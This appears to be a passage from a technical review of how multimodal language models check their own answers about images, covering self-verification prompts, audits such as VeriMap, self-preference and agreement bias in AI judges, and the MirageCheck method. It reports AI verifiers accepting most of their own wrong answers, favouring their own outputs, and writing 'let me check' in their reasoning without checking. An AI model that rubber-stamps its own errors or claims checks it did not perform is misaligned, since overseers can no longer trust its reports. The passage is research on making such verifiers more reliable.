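**Blanked image.** Han and colleagues don't ask a question about a caption at all. Their method, EGVCA, measures how probable the model finds a claim with the real image and with an input of zeros in its place:

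*E*(claim) = average log-probability per token with the image − average log-probability per token with the blank

If the averages are −1.2 and −1.6, *E* is 0.4. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.25, so the claim would pass. A sentence that sounds plausible whatever the image shows scores close to zero and fails.

The average can hide a single wrong word, though. Suppose "three" is wrong in "There are three trucks", and the image raises the log-probability of "trucks" by 2 but doesn't change the log-probabilities of the other three words. If each word is one token, *E* is 0.5, and the claim passes despite the wrong number.

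In captions by LLaVA-1.5, EGVCA cut CHAIR per caption from 21.9% to 10.9% and CHAIR per mention from 7.1% to 5.8%, largely by shortening the captions. It always keeps the first sentence, tests the rest in order, and discards the first one that fails and everything after it. This truncated 92% of the captions, and the average length fell from 3.3 sentences to 1.5.

Shorter captions contain fewer errors even without a check. Han and colleagues found that invented objects made up 4.1% of object mentions in first sentences and 17.9% in fourth and later ones. Keeping only the first sentence of every caption would therefore have given invented-object rates of 4.1% per mention and at most 6.7% per caption. Both rates are lower than EGVCA's, though the captions would be about a third shorter. The caption results therefore provide little evidence about whether *E* can tell true claims from false ones.

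POPE is a better test because every answer has the same length. There, EGVCA adjusts the model's preference for yes over no, using both the evidence for the named object and the effect of the image on that preference. Average F1 for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 84.1 to 86.5, but fell to 81.9 when EGVCA used only the evidence for the named object. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.4% when the absent objects were random, but fell from 83.5% to 81.0% when they were adversarial, meaning the ones a model is most likely to invent.

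### Direct prompts and self-written questions

In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B to check its own short answers. Five prompts asked directly for a yes or no on the answer, each with a different criterion. In the other three, the model first wrote and answered one, two or three questions of its own. After a "no", the model received a message that a verifier disagreed, then tried again.

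The tests covered everyday photographs (VQA), school science (ScienceQA) and pictures of tables (TableVQA). The table shows the accuracy of the final answers, in percent:

| Check | VQA | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.41 | 79.83 | 52.76 |
| Is the answer correct? | 47.23 | 81.71 | 55.00 |
| Does visible evidence support it? | 50.78 | 81.90 | 55.67 |
| Is the evidence it would require there? | **52.36** | **82.20** | 55.33 |
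| Does it fit the question and the whole scene? | 52.11 | 81.85 | **57.00** |
| Does it contain a mistake? | 51.86 | 81.64 | **57.00** |
| One self-written question | 51.72 | 81.36 | 53.66 |
| Two self-written questions | 50.64 | 80.94 | 52.11 |
| Three self-written questions | 50.21 | 80.58 | 51.44 |

Every direct prompt beat having no check, but none was best on all three benchmarks. The general question about correctness came last among the direct prompts on VQA and TableVQA, so telling the model what to look for seems to help. The choice of prompt mattered most on VQA, where the direct prompts ranged from 47.23% to 52.36%. On ScienceQA they were within 0.6 points of each other.

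More self-written questions lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. On TableVQA, two or three questions made the model slightly less accurate than no check at all. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions can carry over the model's original uncertainty, draw attention away from what the user asked, or introduce new errors before the verdict.

These figures measure the effect of retrying as well as checking, because a verifier that rejects more answers gives the model more attempts. An ordinary self-verification baseline in the same paper averaged 2.88 attempts on VQA out of a maximum of three, so it used all three on at least 88% of the questions. Any gain therefore came mostly from answering again, with little selection of which answers needed another attempt.

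Oddly, Zhu and colleagues report the same scores, to two decimals, for the direct prompts and for five single-prompt versions of the system they later train. If training contributed to these scores, comparing them with the scores for self-written questions is unfair. This would not affect the decline from one self-written question to three.

This is compatible with Chain-of-Verification, where the improvement came from self-written questions, because the questions served a different purpose there. A biography contains a dozen or more facts, which the questions separate. A short answer such as "3.14%" is already a single claim, so additional questions have nothing to separate and can easily be irrelevant.

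Chain-of-Verification could also improve a list just by dropping doubtful names, but rejecting a wrong answer to a visual question gains nothing unless the next attempt is right. Its factored variant hides the draft while the model answers the check questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe no such separation for their self-written questions. Llama 65B was also given worked examples of good check questions and had about twenty times as many parameters as the model that wrote questions here.

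Zhu and colleagues also adapted Chain-of-Verification to images. It raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 55.1% to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 60.5% to 63.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The ordinary self-verification baseline reached 57.5% and 63.6%, so Chain-of-Verification did no better on short answers.

For the loading-dock draft, these results favour asking one open question per claim, each in a fresh conversation. If a user had asked only how many trucks there were, a single direct check with a specific criterion would be better, and writing further questions would probably do harm.

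## How often models accept their own mistakes

Most of the tests in the previous section scored the corrected text, which mixes the quality of the verdicts with the effect of rewriting or retrying. Jin and colleagues scored the verdicts alone, in an audit they call VeriMap. Six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from five collections of medical images. Each model then received the image, the question and its own unchanged answer in a new conversation, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. To determine which answers were actually correct, a text-only model compared them with the reference answers. A human expert agreed with this grading on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

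On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The table gives each model's average over the five collections. The false-rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 17% | 53% |
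| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 53% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 3% | 53% |

No model was much better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The models differed mainly in how often they judged their answers correct. Medical training didn't help. The three medical models, Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, accepted 79% of their wrong answers on average, compared with 63% for the other three. False acceptance exceeded false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection.

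An answer that such a verifier marks "correct" is only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one. In a sample of these questions, about 41% of the models' first answers were right. Out of 100 answers, a verifier with the average error rates would accept 33 of the 41 right ones and 42 of the 59 wrong ones. About 44% of the accepted answers would then be right, compared with 41% before any checking.

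Medical images are unusually hard, though. Jin and colleagues also compared five models on samples of medical and general images, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the general ones. They use this comparison only to explain why they studied medicine. Subtracting that difference from 71% gives a rough guess of 37–49% for everyday photographs. The loading-dock draft contains two false claims, so a verifier that accepted false claims at that rate would catch both 26–40% of the time if its verdicts were independent.

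Models can also accept their own mistakes at higher rates on everyday images. In the caption test by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 confirmed about 61% of the objects it had invented, but it is an older model.

### Favouring one's own answers

A verifier that accepts almost every answer will also accept most of its own errors, even if it has no bias towards them. To separate leniency from such bias, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every model's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then estimated how much the odds of acceptance rose when a verifier judged its own error, using a statistical model that allowed for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept.

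The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1. With Lingshu's odds ratio of 2.32, the lowest of the six models tested, it would accept 70% of its own comparable errors, and with MedGemma's 8.53, the highest, it would accept 90%.

HuatuoGPT was the most lenient verifier, accepting more of its own wrong answers than any other model did. But its odds ratio for favouring its own answers was 4.36, about half of MedGemma's.

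It is less clear that models favour their errors in particular. In a follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The difference between these gaps is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but much of it comes from Gemma-4, where it was 26 points, compared with an average of 3.3 for the other five models. On the odds scale, four of the six models showed a slightly weaker preference for their own wrong answers than for their own right ones.

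These models accept their own answers more often than another model's, and most of that difference applies to right and wrong answers alike. One would expect this if a verifier simply works out the answer again and compares, because its new answer would match its own earlier answer more often than another model's, whether or not the earlier answer was right.

Self-preference also appears in larger commercial models when they grade outputs instead of giving a yes or no. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every representative model tested. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. Models also tended to favour outputs from related models. Among the Qwen-based models, nine of twelve pairings showed this preference. A verifier from the same family as the model that wrote the draft may therefore be less independent than it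 looks.

### Leniency towards other models' work

Models also accept too many mistakes when they judge work they did not produce. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web, desktop and robot tasks. Its main comparison used about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the web tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers, carried out the desktop tasks. Each judge received the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, then labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures.

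| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% |

Failure detection is described in the paper's summary as "as low as 50%", but it was below that for four of the 14 model configurations in the main comparison. Andrade and colleagues call the pattern agreement bias. A preference for their own writing can't explain it, because most of the judges had not done the work themselves and none saw any text that the agents had written. The bias was worse when the judge was weak or the agent was strong.

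In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest product of some kind. The agent searches for the product, opens the first result and adds it to the basket without sorting by price. The verifier accepts this and writes a plausible justification. A verifier's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that its verdict is right.

Majority voting, a common fix, did little to help Gemini 2.5 Flash detect failures. Taking the majority of eight verdicts changed its detection rate from 47% to 48% on web tasks and from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks. Voting removes random mistakes, but a single verdict on a failed web task was right only about 48% of the time, so there was often no correct majority. TACO pools a verifier's answers to several wordings of a question, which has the same weakness when the model is consistently wrong.

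When the judge could choose only "success" or "failure", failure detection on web tasks fell from 47% to 36%. The judge had probably been using the middle label for attempts that it would otherwise have passed. A claim checker could also allow "unclear" as an answer alongside "yes" and "no", and recheck any claim marked "unclear".

These rates don't transfer directly to claims about a photograph, because "Has the agent completed the shopping task?" is a vaguer question than "Are there three trucks?" and the evidence is spread over many screenshots. The reference verdicts came from scripts, some of which accepted sloppy attempts like the one above. But the experiment does show that a second model can be too lenient even when it is independent of the first.

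### Step-by-step critiques

A rejection is more useful if it also identifies what is wrong. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this, using 1,645 answers to visual questions, each with a short chain of reasoning. Human annotators marked all 5,604 steps as right or wrong and explained every error. The researchers asked 24 models to do the same.

They also measured whether a critique helped a model correct the answer. Their score, correction gain, is the share of wrong answers the model fixes minus the share of right answers it spoils. If it fixes 30 of 100 wrong answers but spoils 10 of 100 right ones, the gain is 20 percentage points.

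| Model | Gain with a human critique | Gain with its own critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +76.2 | +28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +73.7 | +25.6 |
| InternVL2-76B | +72.7 | +11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | +31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +40.3 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | +34.8 | −11.7 |

Nine of the 23 models that could attempt corrections did more harm than good when using their own critiques. All 23 improved the answers when given human critiques, so most of them could use good feedback but couldn't produce it. The gap between the results with human critiques and with the models' own somewhat overstates what better checking could achieve, because a human explanation of an error can nearly reveal the correct answer. The answers came from seven models, so most critics were mostly judging other models' work, and the results are evidence of weak criticism in general more than of models favouring their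 own answers.

The critiques failed in three typical ways.

Models were worse at criticising what an answer said about the image than at criticising its logic. On a scale that combines verdicts and explanations, GPT-4o's critiques scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks. People did better on perception (88.5) than on reasoning (84.6). Even in the reasoning tasks, a manual review traced 38% of the critique errors to perception alone and another 22% to a mixture of perception and reasoning.

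Every model marked answers and steps incorrect less often than the annotators did. LLaVA-1.6-34B rejected only 5.7% of those it checked, although 31% of the answers and 24% of the steps were wrong. Even if every rejection had been correct, it would have caught at most about a quarter of the errors.

Once a model had found a mistake, it tended to reject later steps that didn't depend on it, as if the error had spread. The researchers confirmed this by inserting one error into the middle of otherwise correct reasoning, after which models rejected many more of the steps that followed. In the loading dock example, a verifier that noticed the wrong truck count might also reject the sign, which would be a false rejection. A model can therefore be too lenient about the first error and too strict about later steps.

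Larger models were much better at marking answers and steps as right or wrong, and most models below 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Nearly all the self-checking results in the previous section come from models well below that size, although small models have improved since 2024.

A method called LookBack improved critiques by having the model check answers piece by piece. The model turns each step into short questions, answers them from the image and then writes its critique. This raised InternVL2-26B's critique score from 25.2 to 38.7, with most of the improvement on perception tasks. It raised GPT-4o's score from 52.2 to 57.7 and its gain from self-correction from 28.8 to 34.9 points. GPT-4o also called 33% of the answers it checked incorrect, up from 24%. That is slightly more than the true share of wrong answers, so some of the extra rejections may have been mistaken.

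### Choosing the best of several answers

Another way to test a verifier is to have it pick the best of several answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six small models on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA. Five of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Each model answered every question four times. The final answer was either the most common of the four or the one the model picked as best, with or without seeing the diagram. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each method and of a single answer.

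| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Own choice, with image | Own choice, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.0 | **16.3** | 15.6 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | **30.2** | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | **44.6** | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | **46.4** | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | **52.1** | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | **61.9** | 59.9 | 59.8 |

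Majority voting scored higher than the model's own choice for four of the six models and at most 0.4 points lower for the other two. The five reasoning models were also tested on MathVista, and on both tests with eight answers instead of four. Voting scored higher in 19 of these 20 comparisons. It also improved on a single answer for every model in the table, whereas choosing with the image made three of them worse.

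VLAA-Thinker-3B's very low score of 27.5% is probably a poor measure of its judgement. Picking one of the four answers at random should have scored close to the accuracy of a single answer, so a score this low suggests that the selection step failed. The researchers observed that the two VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of picking one of the answers as instructed.

The GeoQA results don't support the paper's more surprising claim that the models verify better without the image. Removing the diagram helped the two VLAA-Thinker models and slightly hurt the other four. Across the 20 comparisons, hiding the image was better in ten, worse in nine and the same in one. The results do suggest that the image contributed little to the choice. In geometry, that may be partly because the question and the proposed solutions already describe the diagram.

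The title refers to "aha moments", in which a model interrupts its reasoning to check a step or start again. Wu, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify these moments and concluded that they don't make answers more accurate, but their figures are less clear-cut. In three of five cases, selected answers containing such a moment were right more often than the model's answers overall, for example 65.5% compared with 61.9% for VL-Rethinker. Models may pause more often on some kinds of question than on others, so the comparison can't establish whether the pauses help. Even in the best case, about a third of the answers with visible self-checking were wrong.

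For a short answer such as the number of trucks, one simple way to use extra computation is to ask the question several times and take the most common reply. This won't help if the model miscounts the same way every time.

### Results on newer models

No published test seems to measure how often the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, accept their own false statements about an image. The closest evidence is about slightly older models judging someone else's work.

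For *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 insert one error into each of 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, and human experts checked the results. A model passed only if it detected an error and chose the right type from four options. Gemini 3 Pro passed 61.4% of the time, GPT-5.2 58.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 55.2%. A model could fail by missing the error or by choosing the wrong type, so Gemini's false acceptance rate was at most 39%. The test had no error-free chains, so it could not measure false rejection.

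In another version, the models knew there was an error and only had to name its type. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude scored 5 or 6 points higher, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 18% to 39%. Having to decide whether there was an error therefore lowered Llama's score much more than the others'. But even when they knew there was an error, the three stronger models named the wrong type 33–39% of the time.

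A stronger model can also be prone to the opposite mistake. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 140 web tasks attempted by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. They ran two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, first with their original models and then with GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
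|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 65.5% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73.0% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 72.5% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer failures but rejected about half of the successes. WebVoyager improved overall, while WebJudge got slightly worse. On a second set of 106 tasks, both judges still accepted more than a quarter of the failures with GPT-5.2. The judge's design also mattered. Rosset and colleagues built a judge around GPT-5.2 that matched each task requirement to the most relevant screenshots. This reduced false acceptance to 1% on the first set and 8% on the second, but the judge still rejected nearly a third of the successes.

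*VeriCUA* (October 2026) reports a similar result. Its vision-language judge accepted 15% of failed phone tasks and 28% of failed desktop tasks, and it rejected 30% of successful phone tasks and 25% of successful desktop tasks. Both kinds of error are therefore worth measuring when using a recent model as a verifier, because an overly strict verifier leads a correction procedure to delete or rewrite correct statements.

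### Why wrong answers pass

The simplest explanation is that the model misreads the image in the same way twice. When the VeriMap models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one about three times in four. The explanation fits the odds ratios, since another model may not misread the image in the same way. It also fits the weak critiques of perception in *VISCO*.

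Repeated misreading can't fully explain why models accept their own mistakes, however. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 85.5% of the questions on which it had correctly named the type of error, and 74.5% of those on which it had not. The abilities to answer and to diagnose are clearly related, but Gemini could still answer most of the questions whose errors it misdiagnosed.

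Seeing a proposed answer can also influence a model's verdict. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it about a conflicting answer to the same question. It accepted the conflicting answer too in 73% of cases. When one answer was yes and the other no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 pairs. Misreading the image can't explain this, because any consistent reading would rule out one of the two answers.

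Such anchoring may be weaker in larger models. On 200 of the questions from Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered about as accurately with a faulty chain of reasoning in the prompt as without one. But this test had the models answer questions, and they may be more easily anchored when judging someone's answer.

A third possible cause is training that rewards agreement. Andrade and colleagues suggest that models trained on human ratings may confuse what is true with what pleases the rater. Wu, Ding and colleagues point to training examples in which the expected reply usually agrees with the user. Both explanations are plausible and would explain why models are lenient when judging work they didn't produce, but neither team tested them by changing the training.

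The closest thing to such a test is LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge answers. Its 72-billion-parameter version had a correction gain of +15.4 points with its own critiques, compared with −10.2 for LLaVA-OneVision, the general model it was built from. Training can evidently make a model a better critic, but this result doesn't prove that agreement-rewarding data made the original a poor one.

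These causes need different remedies. Hiding the draft keeps it from anchoring the model but doesn't fix a misreading of the image, and the VeriMap models corrected only about 8% of their errors when they answered again without seeing the draft. A different model may read the image correctly but still accept claims too easily. Stricter instructions or a higher acceptance threshold can reduce this leniency, but a model that can't tell the tablet from a clipboard will then reject more true claims along with the false ones.

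## Building a check that can show the answer is wrong

A model that mistakes a tablet for a clipboard may be anchored by its own answer or may not have looked closely enough at the image. Jin and colleagues tested the obvious remedies, hiding the answer and making the model look again, on the medical questions from their audit. Neither did much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Hiding the answer

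In the first test, the models answered each question again in a new conversation that did not contain their earlier answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In an appendix count covering 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, and only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

Most of these errors therefore do not depend on seeing the earlier answer. Anchoring can still do harm, since Phi-4 often accepted two contradictory answers when it saw them one at a time. A second answer can still help, because disagreement is a warning sign. On PMC-VQA, one of the five collections, Jin and colleagues withdrew the verifier's acceptance whenever the second answer disagreed with the first. False acceptance fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, false rejection rose from 14.8% to 18.7%, and balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.2%.

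Using the second answer as the only check was worse than asking for a plain verdict. Across the five collections, it accepted 89.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 72.9% for the verdict.

Much newer models also repeat their errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had GPT-6.1 click on targets in screenshots. A second call to the same model exposed only 17% of its misses.

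Factored Chain-of-Verification also hides the draft, but each of its questions sets a smaller task than the one that produced the error. Asking "How many trucks are there?" again repeats the original task. If the model counted a trailer as a separate truck, asking "How many driver's cabs are visible?" is more likely to expose the mistake.

### Making the model look again

For the second test, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same collection, usually one used for the same type of question. The models then judged the same answers again. They still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted with the original image, and 70.4% of the right ones.

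About a third of the acceptances disappeared, so the verdicts depended partly on the image. But right and wrong acceptances disappeared at nearly the same rate, so this sensitivity does little to help tell them apart. The surviving acceptances don't prove that the models ignored the image, because a similar photograph of a loading dock might also show a woman with a tablet, and "tablet" would still be the right answer.

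Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, avoided this problem with 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. After a model reasoned about the first image, the researchers swapped in the second, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own reasoning, and let it continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. When the request to look again came in a new message from the user, accuracy was 85.4%, even though the old reasoning was still in the conversation.

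Models trained to reason at length were more vulnerable. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version. All 15 models were open, because the test requires control over the model's unfinished text. For these models at least, "let me check" in the middle of an answer is poor evidence that the model checked anything.

A separate instruction can make a model look at the image, but in a real check the image is unchanged, so the model may misread it in the same way again. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to re-examine the relevant part of the image when judging 1,280 reasoning steps. The average probability it gave to the right verdict rose by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Jin and colleagues marked the relevant area in 194 cases.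 This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4, again with no clear gain in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues found that models judged statements more accurately when the prompt included a fact that settled the question. Using 40 medical images, they asked five models to judge statements about whether a marked area was in the left or right half of the image, or in the upper or lower half. The models' explicit verdicts were right 60.4% of the time when the prompt included the deciding coordinate, 52.9% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, and 54.8% when it included neither. Even with the deciding coordinate, about 40% of the verdicts were wrong, so these models also have trouble using evidence.

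### Setting the standard before seeing the answer

Andrade and colleagues tried to counter the leniency they had found in judges of web and desktop tasks. Their method, self-grounded verification, uses two calls to the same model:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but not the agent's actions. It describes how someone would normally complete such a task.
2. The model receives its own description along with the full attempt, and judges the attempt.

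In the shopping example from the previous section, the description would probably mention sorting or comparing prices, so the judge could detect that the agent did neither. The table shows results before and after adding the first call.

| Judge | Failures detected | Successes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 92% → 89% | 60% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 60% → 74% |
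| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 81% → 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the largest gains in both failure detection (25 points) and accuracy (14 points). Every judge in the table also rejected slightly more successes, though some of those were sloppy attempts that the scoring scripts had passed.

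The model has to write the standard in a separate call from the verdict. On web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures with an ordinary prompt and 49% when it wrote the standard and the verdict in one reply. Splitting these into two calls raised detection to 67%, and a prompt written specifically for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that a model that can see the attempt writes a standard to fit it. Adding a web search tool to the ordinary prompt didn't help, so a lack of outside knowledge was probably not the main problem.

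Many of the remaining misses were failures of perception. Knowing what success looks like doesn't help a model that can't see whether the attempt achieved it. In one case, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in an image.

For photographs, the same idea means describing the image before seeing the proposed answer. Jin and colleagues adapted the method in this way, which reduced false acceptance on their medical questions from 72.9% to 58.9% but raised balanced accuracy only from 55.5% to 57.8%. General descriptions can miss the detail that matters. For example, "The woman is holding a flat, rectangular object" is true whether she is holding a tablet or a clipboard.

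### Contrast, Measure and Bind

MirageCheck, the method Jin and colleagues propose, looks for that detail directly. It starts with an ordinary verdict and rechecks only the answers the verifier accepted. For each of these, the model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, and this second answer becomes the rival. Three steps follow, each in a new conversation. Suppose the verifier has accepted "clipboard" and the rival is "tablet".

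| Step | What the model sees | What it does not see | Possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | the question, "clipboard" and "tablet" | the image | "What is at the top edge of the object, and what is its front surface like?" |
| Measure | the image and the new question | both answers | "There is no clip. The front is smooth, dark and reflective." |
| Bind | the observation and both answers, in random order | the image, and which answer was the original | "The observation supports 'tablet'." |

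The observation supports "tablet", so the system withdraws its acceptance of "clipboard". If Measure had reported a metal clip and sheets of paper, Bind should have chosen "clipboard", and the system would have kept its acceptance.

Contrast can't answer its own question because it isn't given the image. Measure isn't shown either answer, so it can't just agree with one, and Bind can't favour the original answer because it isn't told which one that is. The rival answer is used to suggest what to look for. In a test on two of the collections, using it as a second vote left accuracy unchanged at 63.0%. When the model instead chose between the answers using the visual observation, accuracy rose to 64.3% and false acceptance fell from 63.2% to 48.3%. The model also saw the reasoning behind the rival answer in that test, so the observation may not explain all of the improvement.

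### How much MirageCheck improves the verdicts

The table averages the results over six models and five medical collections. The false-rejection rates follow from the other two columns.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 72.91% | 16% | 55.52% |
| Self-grounded verification | 58.89% | 26% | 57.78% |
| MirageCheck | 39.51% | 38% | 61.24% |

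These figures come from the paper's main results table, in which MirageCheck reduces false acceptance by 19.4 points compared with self-grounded verification. The paper also gives a reduction of 14.63 points, which matches the per-model averages in its appendix. There, false acceptance falls from 59.40% to 44.77%, and MirageCheck's balanced accuracy is only 59.8%. Both tables cover the same 30 combinations of model and collection, so their averages should agree. Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

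A balanced accuracy of 61% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Out of 100 answers of which 41 are right, the share in the sample described earlier, MirageCheck would accept about 25 right answers and 23 wrong ones. About 52% of the accepted answers would then be right, compared with 44% after a plain verdict. MirageCheck would also reject 16 of the 41 right answers, about twice as many as a plain verdict. It can only add rejections, because it never reconsiders an answer that the first verdict rejected.

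Extra strictness alone can't explain the gain in balanced accuracy, since withdrawing acceptances at random would push it towards 50%. But MirageCheck is only modestly selective. Compared with the plain verdict, it withdrew about 46% of the false acceptances and 26% of the true ones. An earlier version, which used a fixed rule instead of Bind, withdrew 23.9% and 12.1%. The full method catches many more errors than the earlier version, but both lose a similar number of right answers for each error caught.

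MirageCheck had higher balanced accuracy than self-grounded verification in 23 of the 30 combinations. MedXpert-QA was the only collection where balanced accuracy fell, from 52.48% to 51.75%, slightly below the 52.00% of a plain verdict. False acceptance fell from 56% to 42% on that collection, but the reported figures imply that MirageCheck rejected 54% of the right answers. When a model can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, a stricter procedure mostly replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

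Jin and colleagues also removed one step at a time on part of the PathVQA collection:

| Version | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full MirageCheck | 52.98% | 58.28% |
| Without Contrast | 72.42% | 53.49% |
| Without Measure | 68.80% | 54.61% |
| Without Bind | 68.80% | 45.38% |

Each version removed a step without replacing it, so the table mainly shows that the steps depend on one another. The full method accepted 32.4% of wrong answers on the whole collection and did much worse on this subset. A finer test kept all the steps but gave Measure both answers, which raised false acceptance by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Identifying the original answer in Bind's input raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

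MirageCheck used an average of 9.17 model calls per answer on two of the collections. To see whether the extra calls explained the improvement, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine plain verdicts. On the 1,103 cases where every method in the comparison returned a verdict, MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers and the vote accepted 76%. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers (25% versus 11%), but its balanced accuracy was higher (60% versus 57%).

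The description of the method leaves open what to do when the second answer means the same as the first. Contrast then has nothing to distinguish, and Bind would be choosing between two versions of the same answer. A system should detect this and mark the claim as untested instead of treating the agreement as support.

### Writing the question

These experiments suggest some rules for writing a check:

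- **Ask about a visible difference.** "What is at the top edge of the object?" can separate a clipboard from a tablet. "Is this answer correct?" leaves the model to decide what to look for.
- **Leave out both answers and anything that assumes one of them.** "What is written on the paper?" already assumes that the woman is holding paper.
- **Send the question as a new instruction in a fresh conversation.** Asking for a check at the end of a long reply is weaker.
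- **Decide beforehand what each observation would mean.** A clip and loose paper support "clipboard", and a glass screen supports "tablet". If the woman's hand covers the top edge and glare hides the surface, the result should be "can't tell".
- **Try the question on examples with known answers.** Include right and wrong claims, because a question that catches every error may also reject most of the truth.

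For counts, it helps to ask the model to list each object with its position and have a program count the entries. Shi, Gan and Jiang gave GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 50 crowded artificial scenes and asked for a list of the shapes and the total for each type. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 scenes but gave wrong totals for 19 of those. Sonnet 5.5 wrote perfect lists for 39 scenes and gave wrong totals for all 39. In one scene, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes but gave totals that added up to 188. Counting the list entries with a program reduced the error by 71–84% without another model call. On photographs with one type of object, the gain was small and not statistically significant, so this method may make little difference for a picture of two trucks.

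Averaging the scores from several wordings is one way to avoid relying on a bad one. Zhu and colleagues give an upper limit for the average squared error of the combined score:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)

Here *K* is the number of wordings, σ² is the largest error variance of any one wording, and ρ is the highest correlation between the errors of two wordings. With five wordings, the limit is 84% of the limit for one wording if ρ is 0.8, and 36% if ρ is 0.2. Five paraphrases of "Is it a clipboard?" will probably make similar errors, so asking about different features, such as the clip, the surface and the thickness, is better. The formula assumes that each wording is right on average, so it doesn't cover a shared bias towards accepting the answer.

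### When no prompt can help

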